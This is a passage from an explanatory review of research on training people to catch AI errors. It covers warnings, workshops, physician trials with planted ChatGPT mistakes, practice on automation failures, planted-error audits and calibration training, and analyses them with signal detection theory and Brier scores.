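- It sounds confident when it is wrong, and may fail a simple problem just after solving a hard one.
- Users should ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts elsewhere.

Students in this group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group. Everyone then attempted eight maths puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of a real answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Students who rejected an answer chose from four alternatives. These never included the rejected answer, so a student who rejected a correct answer could no longer get the puzzle right.

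Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference. These averages are enough to estimate discrimination and criterion for each group. In the control group, for example, d′ is z(44.1%) − z(19.1%), or about 0.72.

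| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | about 0.73 | about 0.51 |
| Full text | 51.3% | 36.8% | about 0.37 | about 0.15 |

On these figures, the students who read the full text were more suspicious and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they and the control group each reviewed 1,000 outputs, of which 5% were wrong, the students with the full text would catch about 4 more of the 50 errors than the control group, and reject about 168 more of the 950 correct outputs. This would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about 47 times as much harm as a needless override, even if every rejected error led to a correct answer.

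Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right alternative only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among four alternatives would have given 25%. With a 32% repair rate, the break-even ratio rises from 47 to nearly 150.

The sample is too small to show that the text reduced discrimination. The final analysis included 36 students, and each judged only four right answers and four wrong ones. The d′ and c values are calculated from group averages and have no significance test, because that would require each student's results. The published averages and standard deviations give an approximate 95% confidence interval of 2 to 33 percentage points for the increase in rejected right answers. The interval for accepted wrong answers runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit.

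Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. This is understandable, since those students can hardly have read it, but it may have made the remaining group more conscientious than the control group. An employer assessing the training would also have to count staff who skim the text.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text produced a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. Aversion would also make sense because the students had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, and every question was a mathematical or logical puzzle. The warning applied equally to all eight answers, so it gave the students reason to doubt every answer but no way to tell which ones to trust.

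The advice on checking was also hard to use. Students were looking at a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT the question again or ask for its reasoning. They could have checked an answer by working through the puzzle, but those given the full text didn't spend more time deciding than the control group. They averaged 1.56 minutes per puzzle, compared with 1.64 for the control group.

Extra time might not have helped. Students who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer on right answers also rejected more of them. Puppart and Aru emphasise the first correlation as a sign that fast thinking causes over-reliance. Together, the two correlations suggest that slower students were more inclined to reject answers, whether right or wrong.

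Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data also reduced over-reliance. The study of 36 Estonian students does not establish that reading about AI makes people worse at supervising it.

### A two-hour workshop

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong, and the class discussed common problems in answers. The pupils then practised in small groups, each with a task and a prompt, the instruction a user types into the model. Each group predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised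 the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils. A control group that had not attended the workshop did the same problems.

The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly depended more on whether the prompt was complete than the control group's did. They also scored slightly higher on the problems, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

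This experiment measured a different skill from Puppart and Aru's, so the results are hard to compare, even though this one looks much better. Clerc and colleagues mainly measured whether pupils noticed a bad question before the AI had answered it. The pupils' d′ for telling complete prompts from incomplete ones was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pupils also judged the AI's answers, which is closer to oversight. But Clerc and colleagues did not collect the chatbot conversations, so they compared these judgements with the quality of the prompt, which only indicates how good the answer probably was.

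The results do suggest that the workshop made needless rejections less harmful. Pupils in the control group scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. Rejecting good advice does little harm if the person has an equally good alternative, but the students choosing among the remaining maths answers had none.

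Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to one group or the other by timetable rather than at random, so a better science teacher or a more attentive class could account for some of the difference. Their analysis treated pupils as independent of their classmates, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They analysed 116 of the original 162 pupils, leaving out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test and 19 who did not finish all six problems.

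### Why the results conflict

Three of these studies reported how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. Each pair of figures below gives the rate with the instruction, then the rate without it.

| Study | Instruction | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | "20% are wrong" | 17% | 13%, 29% | both under 2% |
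| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 17%, 30% | both under 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 32%, 35% | both under 2% |
| Peters and Scharlau | Be sceptical | 20% | 44%, 46% | 15%, 14% |
| Puppart and Aru | Explanatory text | 50% | 49%, 56% | 37%, 19% |

Vicente and Matute's results were quite different from Peters and Scharlau's, but the share of wrong advice was almost the same in both studies, so it doesn't explain much of the difference. The pattern of errors might matter more. Peters and Scharlau's AI failed at random, while Vicente and Matute's always failed on the same mixture of colours, so a participant who noticed the problem once could watch for it afterwards.

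A better explanation is how well people could do the task themselves. Vicente and Matute's participants misjudged only 4% of the critical pictures when they worked without the AI, so a warned person could usually get the answer right by looking at the picture. Peters and Scharlau's participants averaged a d′ of 0.95 when sorting images alone, or about 68% correct for someone who doesn't favour either answer. They would often have been unsure who was right when they disagreed with the AI. Puppart and Aru's students did little better than chance after rejecting a wrong answer.

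However, ability can't be the whole explanation, because the warning barely worked in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, which used the same easy pictures as the second. Some of the differences between these results may be due to chance.

The control groups differed too. Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI made some errors, so they were testing what a request for scepticism adds to a mild warning. Vicente and Matute compared a warning with no warning. An organisation whose staff already see a notice saying "AI can make mistakes" every day should probably expect a result closer to Peters and Scharlau's.

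It isn't clear that practice explains the French workshop's success, because the workshop differed from the other studies in several ways. The others offered little or no practice in spotting an AI's mistakes, but the workshop also lasted far longer than a text or a warning, included discussion with classmates, and was followed by an easier kind of test. To measure the effect of practice, researchers would need to give two randomly assigned groups the same explanation and the same amount of time, let only one group practise, and test both on right and wrong outputs.

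### A 20-hour course

Professional courses are longer still. In a randomised trial that began in Pakistan in June 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained physicians still followed bad AI advice. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. The entry rules in the FindATrial listing, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least 10 hours of instruction, including hands-on practice with a language model.

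In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other's included planted, clinically significant errors. The group with planted errors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

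These physicians were evidently still vulnerable to wrong advice after twenty hours of training. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. If planted errors would also have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 11.6 points, the course achieved nothing on this measure, but if the drop would have been 30 points, the course prevented most of the harm. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial, can't show whether training helps either, because all 60 physicians it enrolled were trained.

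Part of the 11.6-point gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice, which probably raised some scores in the comparison group, rather than harm from the planted errors. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. But only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors affected only those who did, the average gap among them would be about 17 points.

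### Adding a signal for each case

In a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the training but changed what physicians saw on the screen. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, all with previous AI training, to two groups. Both groups assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

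One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

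The traffic light gives the physician information about the specific case, which general instruction doesn't. A doctor who knows that ChatGPT sometimes invents symptoms still has to find the invented one, whereas a red light marks the recommendation to examine. The benchmark figure is closer to an ordinary warning. Because Qazi and colleagues always presented the two together, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from each. A single score across all six cases also combines the benefits of rejecting wrong recommendations and accepting right ones.

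A hospital can't use these two trials to decide whether to spend its money on training or on adding signals to its screens. The second measured what signals add for physicians who have already had training, and neither measured what training adds. The trials also used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things, so the second trial's 7.6 points can't be set against the first trial's 11.6 to conclude that traffic lights undo two thirds of the damage. Signals might also work less well for untrained physicians, who may not know what to do with a red light. A trial that assigned physicians to training, signals, both or neither could measure the effects of each, alone and together.

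Planted errors also give this kind of signal an advantage. The researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Language models that learn from similar material may share their natural mistakes, especially on an unusual patient. The light could then be green above a wrong recommendation, and the physician would have to notice the error despite the added apparent support for the AI's answer.

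## Practising on AI failures

Someone who has read that an AI system makes mistakes may still fail to recognise one. Practice gives her several to recognise and lets her see what happens when she accepts one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe two feedback loops that may make this experience valuable. When a recommendation is correct, accepting it unchecked saves effort without changing the outcome, so she gradually checks less. A failure leads her to check more because she sees what can happen when she skips a check.

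A trainer has to decide which failures to include, how many to use, what order to present them in, what feedback to give, and how many correct outputs to mix in. The evidence is fairly good on the first decision and much thinner on the rest.

### Faults that raise no alarm

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft to study practice on failures. An engineering student supervises its life-support system, in which a valve occasionally leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The student can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, she has to record a reading every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

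*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes an early experiment from this series. During training, a diagnostic aid gave some students wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. Students who had met wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. They did not check the system any more than the others when the aid was silent.

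Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse, using faults that the aid failed to report. They recruited 24 students and later excluded one for not following instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by themselves. On the second day, they practised with the aid, after being warned that it could fail and told to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten practice faults, while for the others it caught and correctly diagnosed all ten. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

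The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
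| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed fault. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups were tiny (the percentages appear to correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11). By the second missed fault, the warned students had almost caught up, apparently because they had learned from one failure during the test what the others learned in training. The advantage of training was that students experienced their first failure when nothing depended on it.

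Practice on missed faults did not reduce commission errors. By the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, the aid had missed at least two faults for every student and four for those who had practised, yet about three quarters of the students accepted the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in how thoroughly they checked the first nine diagnoses. The students seem to have correctly learned that the alarm was unreliable without concluding that the diagnosis might be unreliable too.

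### The second wrong diagnosis

Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether seeing a diagnostic aid make one mistake helps people catch a later one. They trained 88 students to diagnose seven faults without help and admitted only those who passed a test the next day. They told participants that the aid was reliable but imperfect and instructed them to always cross-check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

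Nine of the 44 students encountering their first failure accepted the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had already encountered one (4.5%). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 29 percentage points, so the benefit could be small or very large. Every student had received the warning about failures, so the experiment isolates the added effect of experiencing one.

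The effect lasted for the two hours of the longer sessions. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. They looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not experienced a failure, and did not take significantly longer to decide. When the aid gave a second wrong diagnosis, none of the 22 students who had received 5 correct diagnoses since the first failure accepted it, while 2 of the 22 who had received 20 did. This difference could mean that the effect was fading, or it could be chance.

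Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that concluded training cannot prevent automation bias. Its statement that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency may be compatible with these results, because hours of practice with a working aid mostly teach people that the aid works.

In the Berlin experiments, however, Bahner and colleagues and Reichenbach and colleagues counted how often students accepted wrong diagnoses but did not report how often they rejected correct ones, so we cannot calculate d′ from the results. Extra checking is a more encouraging sign than extra rejection, because a student who checks a correct diagnosis can still accept it.

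### Does practice transfer between kinds of failure?

Practice on missed faults helped students notice missed faults, and practice on wrong diagnoses made them check diagnoses, but neither reliably helped with the other kind of failure. A later process-control experiment had much the same result after a longer delay. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and were tested a week later on both kinds of failure. Those who had trained on missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

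The boundary may not always fall there. Bahner and colleagues point out that Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust did spread between separate functions of a system. Operators may treat an alarm and a diagnosis as different products when they appear separately on a screen. A language model puts everything in the same paragraph, which might encourage distrust to spread. But a reader who has learned to spot invented facts by checking each statement against the source could still overlook a missing fact, because to find it she has to go through the source and ask what the summary should have included.

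The safest design therefore includes every function that the reviewer relies on. If time is short, it may be better to spend more of it on wrong advice than on missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two at the first failure after a run of correct advice. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did.

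### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Teaching people to look at the right evidence may not be enough, because some of the Berlin students looked at it and still missed the error. Eleven students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment accepted the last wrong diagnosis. Six had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when the experimenters stopped the simulation to ask what the readings showed, four of them could not say correctly. Three reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

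Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a similar problem in another experiment. Of 18 students who accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that the readings conflicted with the diagnosis. Students who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than usual.

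These students would get full marks on a checklist that only records whether someone opened the patient's chart. An exercise could require trainees to write down what they read in the chart before they accept or override the AI's output. Feedback could then differ for trainees who never opened the chart, those who misread it, and those who read it correctly but deferred to the AI, since each group needs different help. It is reasonable to infer from the errors that such an exercise would help, but none of these experiments tested one.

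### Lessons about one model's weak spots

Bahner and colleagues chose the practice failures by hand. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice, using data on where people rely on a particular model when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it.

1. People do the task alone, and others do it with the AI, so that the designers know how often each is right and when people tend to use the AI's answer. The examples must be ones the AI was not trained on, or it will look better than it is.
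2. Software turns each example into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that similar images or questions end up close together.
3. An algorithm searches for a region, meaning a cluster of nearby examples, in which people would do better by following a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI".
4. A language model reads examples from inside and outside the region and describes it in plain language. The software then looks for examples that the description fits badly, and the language model revises it.

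The algorithm scores a region by its gain:

gain = Σ (loss from what people do now − loss if they follow the rule)

The sum runs over the examples in the region, and in the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If people now get 40 of 100 examples wrong and would get 25 wrong by following the rule, the gain is 15. Each region must also be within a minimum and maximum size, and a large enough share of its examples must favour the same rule. In one set of tests, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the data, and the required share was at least 80%. The algorithm adds one region at a time and measures each new gain against what people would do with the rules already found.

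Revising a description can add an important detail that the first version missed. For a region of night-time highway photographs with no cars, the first description mentioned the highway and the weather but not the absence of cars. After receiving an example of a busy city street that matched the description too well, the language model eventually produced "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

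Trainees first practised without the AI and saw a card listing the average accuracy of the AI and of people. Each lesson then showed an example from one region and the AI's answer. The trainee gave her own answer and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then saw the rule, the description of the region, the accuracy of people and the AI there, and a gallery of other examples. Trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

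Mozannar and colleagues tried this with people looking for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. The AI was right 78% of the time and people alone 72%. Training improved the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no training. Training had no effect in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Showing people the rules as recommendations without training them on the rules made performance worse.

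People can learn from a regional rule how reliable the AI is on one kind of case, but not which of those answers are wrong. If the AI is right on 60% of law questions, someone who knows no law still can't identify the other 40%. That may be why the method didn't help with the questions, although they differ from the traffic-light photographs in too many ways to be sure.

People also need to be able to tell when a case belongs to a region. The card for the traffic-light task gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 90% on images with more than five. Someone trying to find out whether a blurred photograph contains any traffic lights can hardly use that information, but she can use a rule about empty highways at night.

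In earlier work by the same group, people studied examples and came up with their own descriptions of the regions. Only half described them accurately, and those people performed significantly better than the rest. A written rule might help people who would not have worked out the pattern themselves, but those who found it may simply have been better at the task.

### A debugging exercise that did not help

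*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) found no benefit from giving people practice with feedback. Its 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They answered first without help, then saw the AI's verdict, with the ten words that had most influenced it highlighted in colour. Each person judged ten reviews, completed eight training tasks and then judged ten more reviews. Outside the training tasks, the AI was right on eight of every ten reviews.

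In the training tasks, participants "debugged" the AI by deciding whether its verdict was right and correcting the colours of the highlighted words. They then learned whether they had judged the verdict correctly and which corrections they had missed. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
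| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People's accuracy fell after debugging, mostly because they ignored correct advice. They also kept slightly fewer of their own right answers when the AI was wrong, though they should have kept more if debugging had only made them more suspicious. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the before-and-after changes did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the control group, so something other than debugging, such as fatigue, may have caused it.

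Participants had little skill to build on. Before debugging, when they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 64% of the time if it was wrong and 62% of the time if it was right. These averages are rough because each person saw only two wrong verdicts per set of ten, but they suggest that participants could hardly tell when the AI was wrong in the cases that mattered most. The feedback can't have helped much. For example, one screen explained that "the" should have counted as a somewhat deceptive word rather than a deceptive one.

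The mixture of right and wrong verdicts may have been a problem too. Participants already thought the AI was right on only about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. The debugging tasks then showed them an AI that was right half the time.

He and colleagues also varied the order of the tasks. One group saw the tasks that made the AI look good first, another saw them last, and a third saw all the tasks in random order. The group that saw the AI at its worst first became less willing to switch to its correct advice (43% before, 29% after), but the differences between groups were not significant. A trainer can reasonably start with a few correct outputs, but this experiment doesn't show that the order matters.

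### Failures nobody has collected

All these exercises use failures that somebody already knows about. The limit is explicit in Mozannar and colleagues' method, which makes no recommendation for a case outside every region and assumes that people will handle it as they did before training. The trainee can't tell whether a case falls outside because people already handle that kind well or because the data contains nothing like it.

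The minimum size also excludes rare failures. If a region must contain at least 1% of a set of 7,000 images, it needs at least 70, so a failure that appears in only 20 can't have its own region, however serious it is. If nobody under 25 appears in the data, as in the models of defendants described earlier, no algorithm can find a region of young defendants in which the model does badly.

More data will move the boundary but not remove it, and the next version of the model may have different weaknesses. Practice can prepare people for a new failure only if they learn something that applies beyond the examples, such as comparing each claim with its source. Varying the failures might encourage this, as varied scenarios do in flight training. But the Berlin students already knew how to check both the aid's alarm and its diagnosis, and they still didn't carry their caution from one to the other,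 so trainers can't assume that people who learn a general lesson will apply it.

### Many failures in practice, few at work

If 2% of outputs are wrong, a trainee has to review about 150 to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. Encountering 20 errors takes about 1,000 outputs, or 33 hours at two minutes each. If half the outputs are wrong, she can encounter 20 errors in about 40 outputs, or 80 minutes, but she will have practised for a job in which the AI is wrong half the time.

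People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Part of this can be sensible, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are. In signal detection theory, it is

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (C_false / C_miss)] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and a miss 19 times as costly as a needless override.

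| Share of outputs wrong | Best c | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about −1.5 | 99% | 68% |
| 2% | about +0.5 | 70% | 7% |

A trainee who sets her criterion perfectly for practice will catch nearly every error. If she keeps that criterion at work, she will needlessly override about 670 of every 1,000 outputs, for a loss of 670 units. Accepting everything would lose 380 units, and using the best criterion for the job would lose about 183. If she switches to that best criterion, she will miss 30% of the errors even though her skill has not declined. A high score on a practice set full of errors is therefore a poor predictor of how many errors she will catch at work.

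Rarity can do more harm than this calculation suggests. The formula assumes that she inspects every output with the same care, but someone who has approved 300 correct summaries in a row may barely read the next one, which lowers her d′ too.

Airport security has the same problem, since hardly any bags contain weapons. *Threat image projection* inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they caught them. This gives screeners more targets to find and feedback that ordinary screening seldom provides.

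An organisation could plant errors among real AI outputs in the same way, which would also give it a covert test of its reviewers. Suppose 2 of 1,000 outputs contain real errors and the organisation adds 20 outputs with planted ones. The error rate rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%, and reviewers have only 2% more outputs to check. However, 20 of the 22 errors are planted. If those are all of one kind, reviewers may become good at finding them and no better at finding the two real ones. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors before anyone acts on them.

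### A practice schedule

Suppose a clinic's staff check AI-written summaries against patient records, each check takes two minutes, and about 2% of the summaries contain a serious error. An error may be a false statement or an important omission. The clinic could organise practice as follows.

| Stage | Material | Task | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Without AI | 20 records | List the facts that a summary must contain | Comparison with an expert's list after each record |
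| 2. Learning the failures | 20 summaries, 10 wrong | Find false statements and omissions | Immediate, with the relevant line of the record |
| 3. Checking | 60 summaries, 12 wrong | Write down what the record says, then accept or override | After each decision |
| 4. Working conditions | 150 summaries, 3 wrong | Review at normal speed | At the end |
| 5. At work | Occasional planted errors of both kinds | Normal work | Soon after each decision, before anyone uses the summary |

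Stages 2 to 4 contain 230 summaries, 25 of them wrong, and take about seven hours and forty minutes, not counting breaks or feedback.

The best-supported feature of the training is that trainees experience actual failures as well as hearing about them. Including both false statements and omissions also has experimental support, but that support comes from students supervising a simulated spacecraft, so applying it to clinic staff and language models is a judgement.

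Stage 1 has indirect support. The Berlin students learned to diagnose faults without the aid before using it, and those in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment had to pass a test. Nobody compared them with students who skipped this step, but someone who can't work out what belongs in a summary will struggle to notice what is missing.

The numbers of summaries are judgements, as is the written answer in stage 3, which is meant to stop people from looking at the record without taking it in. In stage 2, half the summaries are wrong so that trainees see enough failures quickly. The trainer should tell them that this rate is artificial and begin with a few correct summaries. The lower error rates in stages 3 and 4 are meant to bring trainees' criterion back towards one that suits the job, but no experiment described here has tested whether 210 summaries are enough. The three errors in stage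 4 are far too few to score an individual.

Any schedule for planting errors in stage 5 is mostly a guess. Reichenbach and colleagues found that one failure still affected checking two hours later, but Manzey and colleagues caution that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work. The clinic could start with one planted error per reviewer each week and plant more if reviewers begin to miss them.

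## Teaching people how confident to be

Practice can teach a reviewer what an AI failure looks like, but she still has to decide how sure to be about each case. Someone who compares AI-written summaries with patient records can be well or badly calibrated about three things:

- Her own answer. If she is 90% sure of what the record shows, she should be right nine times in ten.
- The AI's answer. This is how likely she thinks each summary is to be right.
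- Her ability to tell when the AI is wrong. This is how sure she is that she was right to accept or override a summary.

The reviewer in the earlier example catches 80% of errors when 2% of outputs are wrong. About six in seven of her overrides are unnecessary, but 99.5% of the outputs she accepts are correct. If she feels 90% sure of every decision, her confidence is too low when she accepts an output and far too high when she overrides one.

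Most calibration training deals with people's confidence in their own answers, and a little deals with their confidence in the AI's answers. The experiments below provide much less evidence about people's confidence in their overrides.

### Two parts of the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person states and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score has three parts:

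Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − o)²

Calculating them starts with sorting the N judgements into groups by stated probability. Group k contains n_k judgements with a stated probability of p_k, and the event occurs in a share o_k of them. Across all N judgements, the share is o, and uncertainty, which the person can't affect, is o × (1 − o).

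*Reliability* measures calibration error, so 0 is perfect, which makes the name confusing. *Resolution* measures how well the person's probabilities separate cases where the event occurs from cases where it doesn't, so higher is better. Like d′, it measures discrimination.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 outputs, half of them wrong, before and after a calibration course.

| | Chance of error she states | Outputs actually wrong | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
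|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% for 50 outputs, 5% for the other 50 | 35 and 15 | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2725 |
| After | 80% for the same 50, 20% for the others | 35 and 15 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Before the course, she said 95% when the true figure was 70%, a squared gap of (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625. Answering 50% every time would have given her a better Brier score, 0.25. After the course, her calibration error is much lower, but she still sorts the outputs into the same two groups, so her resolution hasn't changed.

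The improvement can still be valuable. If a miss does 9 units of harm and a needless override does 1, she should override whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. Before the course, she would accept the 50 outputs she rated 5% likely to be wrong, and the 15 errors among them would do 135 units of harm. Afterwards, she rates them 20% likely to be wrong and overrides them all. If overriding repairs every error, the only harm is 35 units from needless overrides. Calibration has moved her criterion in the right direction and shown that she can't sort these outputs well enough to accept any of them.

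### What the training costs

People tend to be too certain, but Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) pointed out that the answers people rate as more probable are more often right. The trouble may therefore lie mainly in how people turn a feeling of confidence into a number, which practice could correct. According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a person can answer hundreds of factual questions in a few hours, discover that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% confident, and start calling that feeling 65%.

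In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements each, with detailed feedback on their calibration after every session. The trainees learned a lot, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with three sessions, found the same pattern.

Trainees need a summary of many answers because they can learn very little about their calibration from a single result. Someone who is 80% sure and wrong may be perfectly calibrated, since answers given with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, instead tested a scoring rule, which awards points according to both confidence and correctness. It did not improve calibration in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Hegeman,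 Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, cite earlier evidence that telling people only whether they were right doesn't improve calibration either.

They also explain why the effective methods take so much time and effort. These usually combine expert instruction with personal feedback, often over several sessions, and a trainer may need 100 or more answers from each person just to estimate how far her confidence is from her accuracy. Overconfidence takes more answers to detect at the high confidence levels that matter in oversight. If someone claims 80% confidence but is right 65% of the time, about 28 answers are enough for her accuracy to fall two standard errors below her claim. Detecting a true accuracy of 95% behind a claimed 98% takes about 87 answers, or nearly three hours of checking summaries at two minutes each.

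Another question is whether the gains from training last. *Developing expert political judgment*, a paper on training for geopolitical forecasting tournaments, criticises earlier studies for relying on students and one-off tasks. A one-off task can't show whether training produced a lasting gain or only prompted people to think harder for a short time.

### Learning from a cautious AI

Hegeman and colleagues tested whether people could become better calibrated just by seeing an AI system's probability estimates. They had 300 online novices judge how likely it was that a white blood cell in a photograph was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

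Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback. The AI was about 94% accurate for everyone, but different groups saw different versions of its predictions:

- One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system.
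- Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched the AI's accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%.
- The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

At the start, all three groups were far too certain. Nearly half of their probability estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, calibration error (the reliability part of the Brier score) fell from .063 to .041. It hardly changed in the other two groups, even though they received the same 100 rounds of right-or-wrong feedback.

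Resolution rose slightly in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, but Hegeman and colleagues found no credible difference between that group's gain and those of the other groups. Classification accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups.

To see what had changed, they fitted a line relating the probabilities people stated to the truth:

log-odds of the true probability = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

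The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 2.94. Perfect calibration means α is 1 and β is 0. β reflects a general tendency to state probabilities that are too low or too high. An α below 1 means people are *over-extreme*, with answers closer to 0% or 100% than their knowledge justifies.

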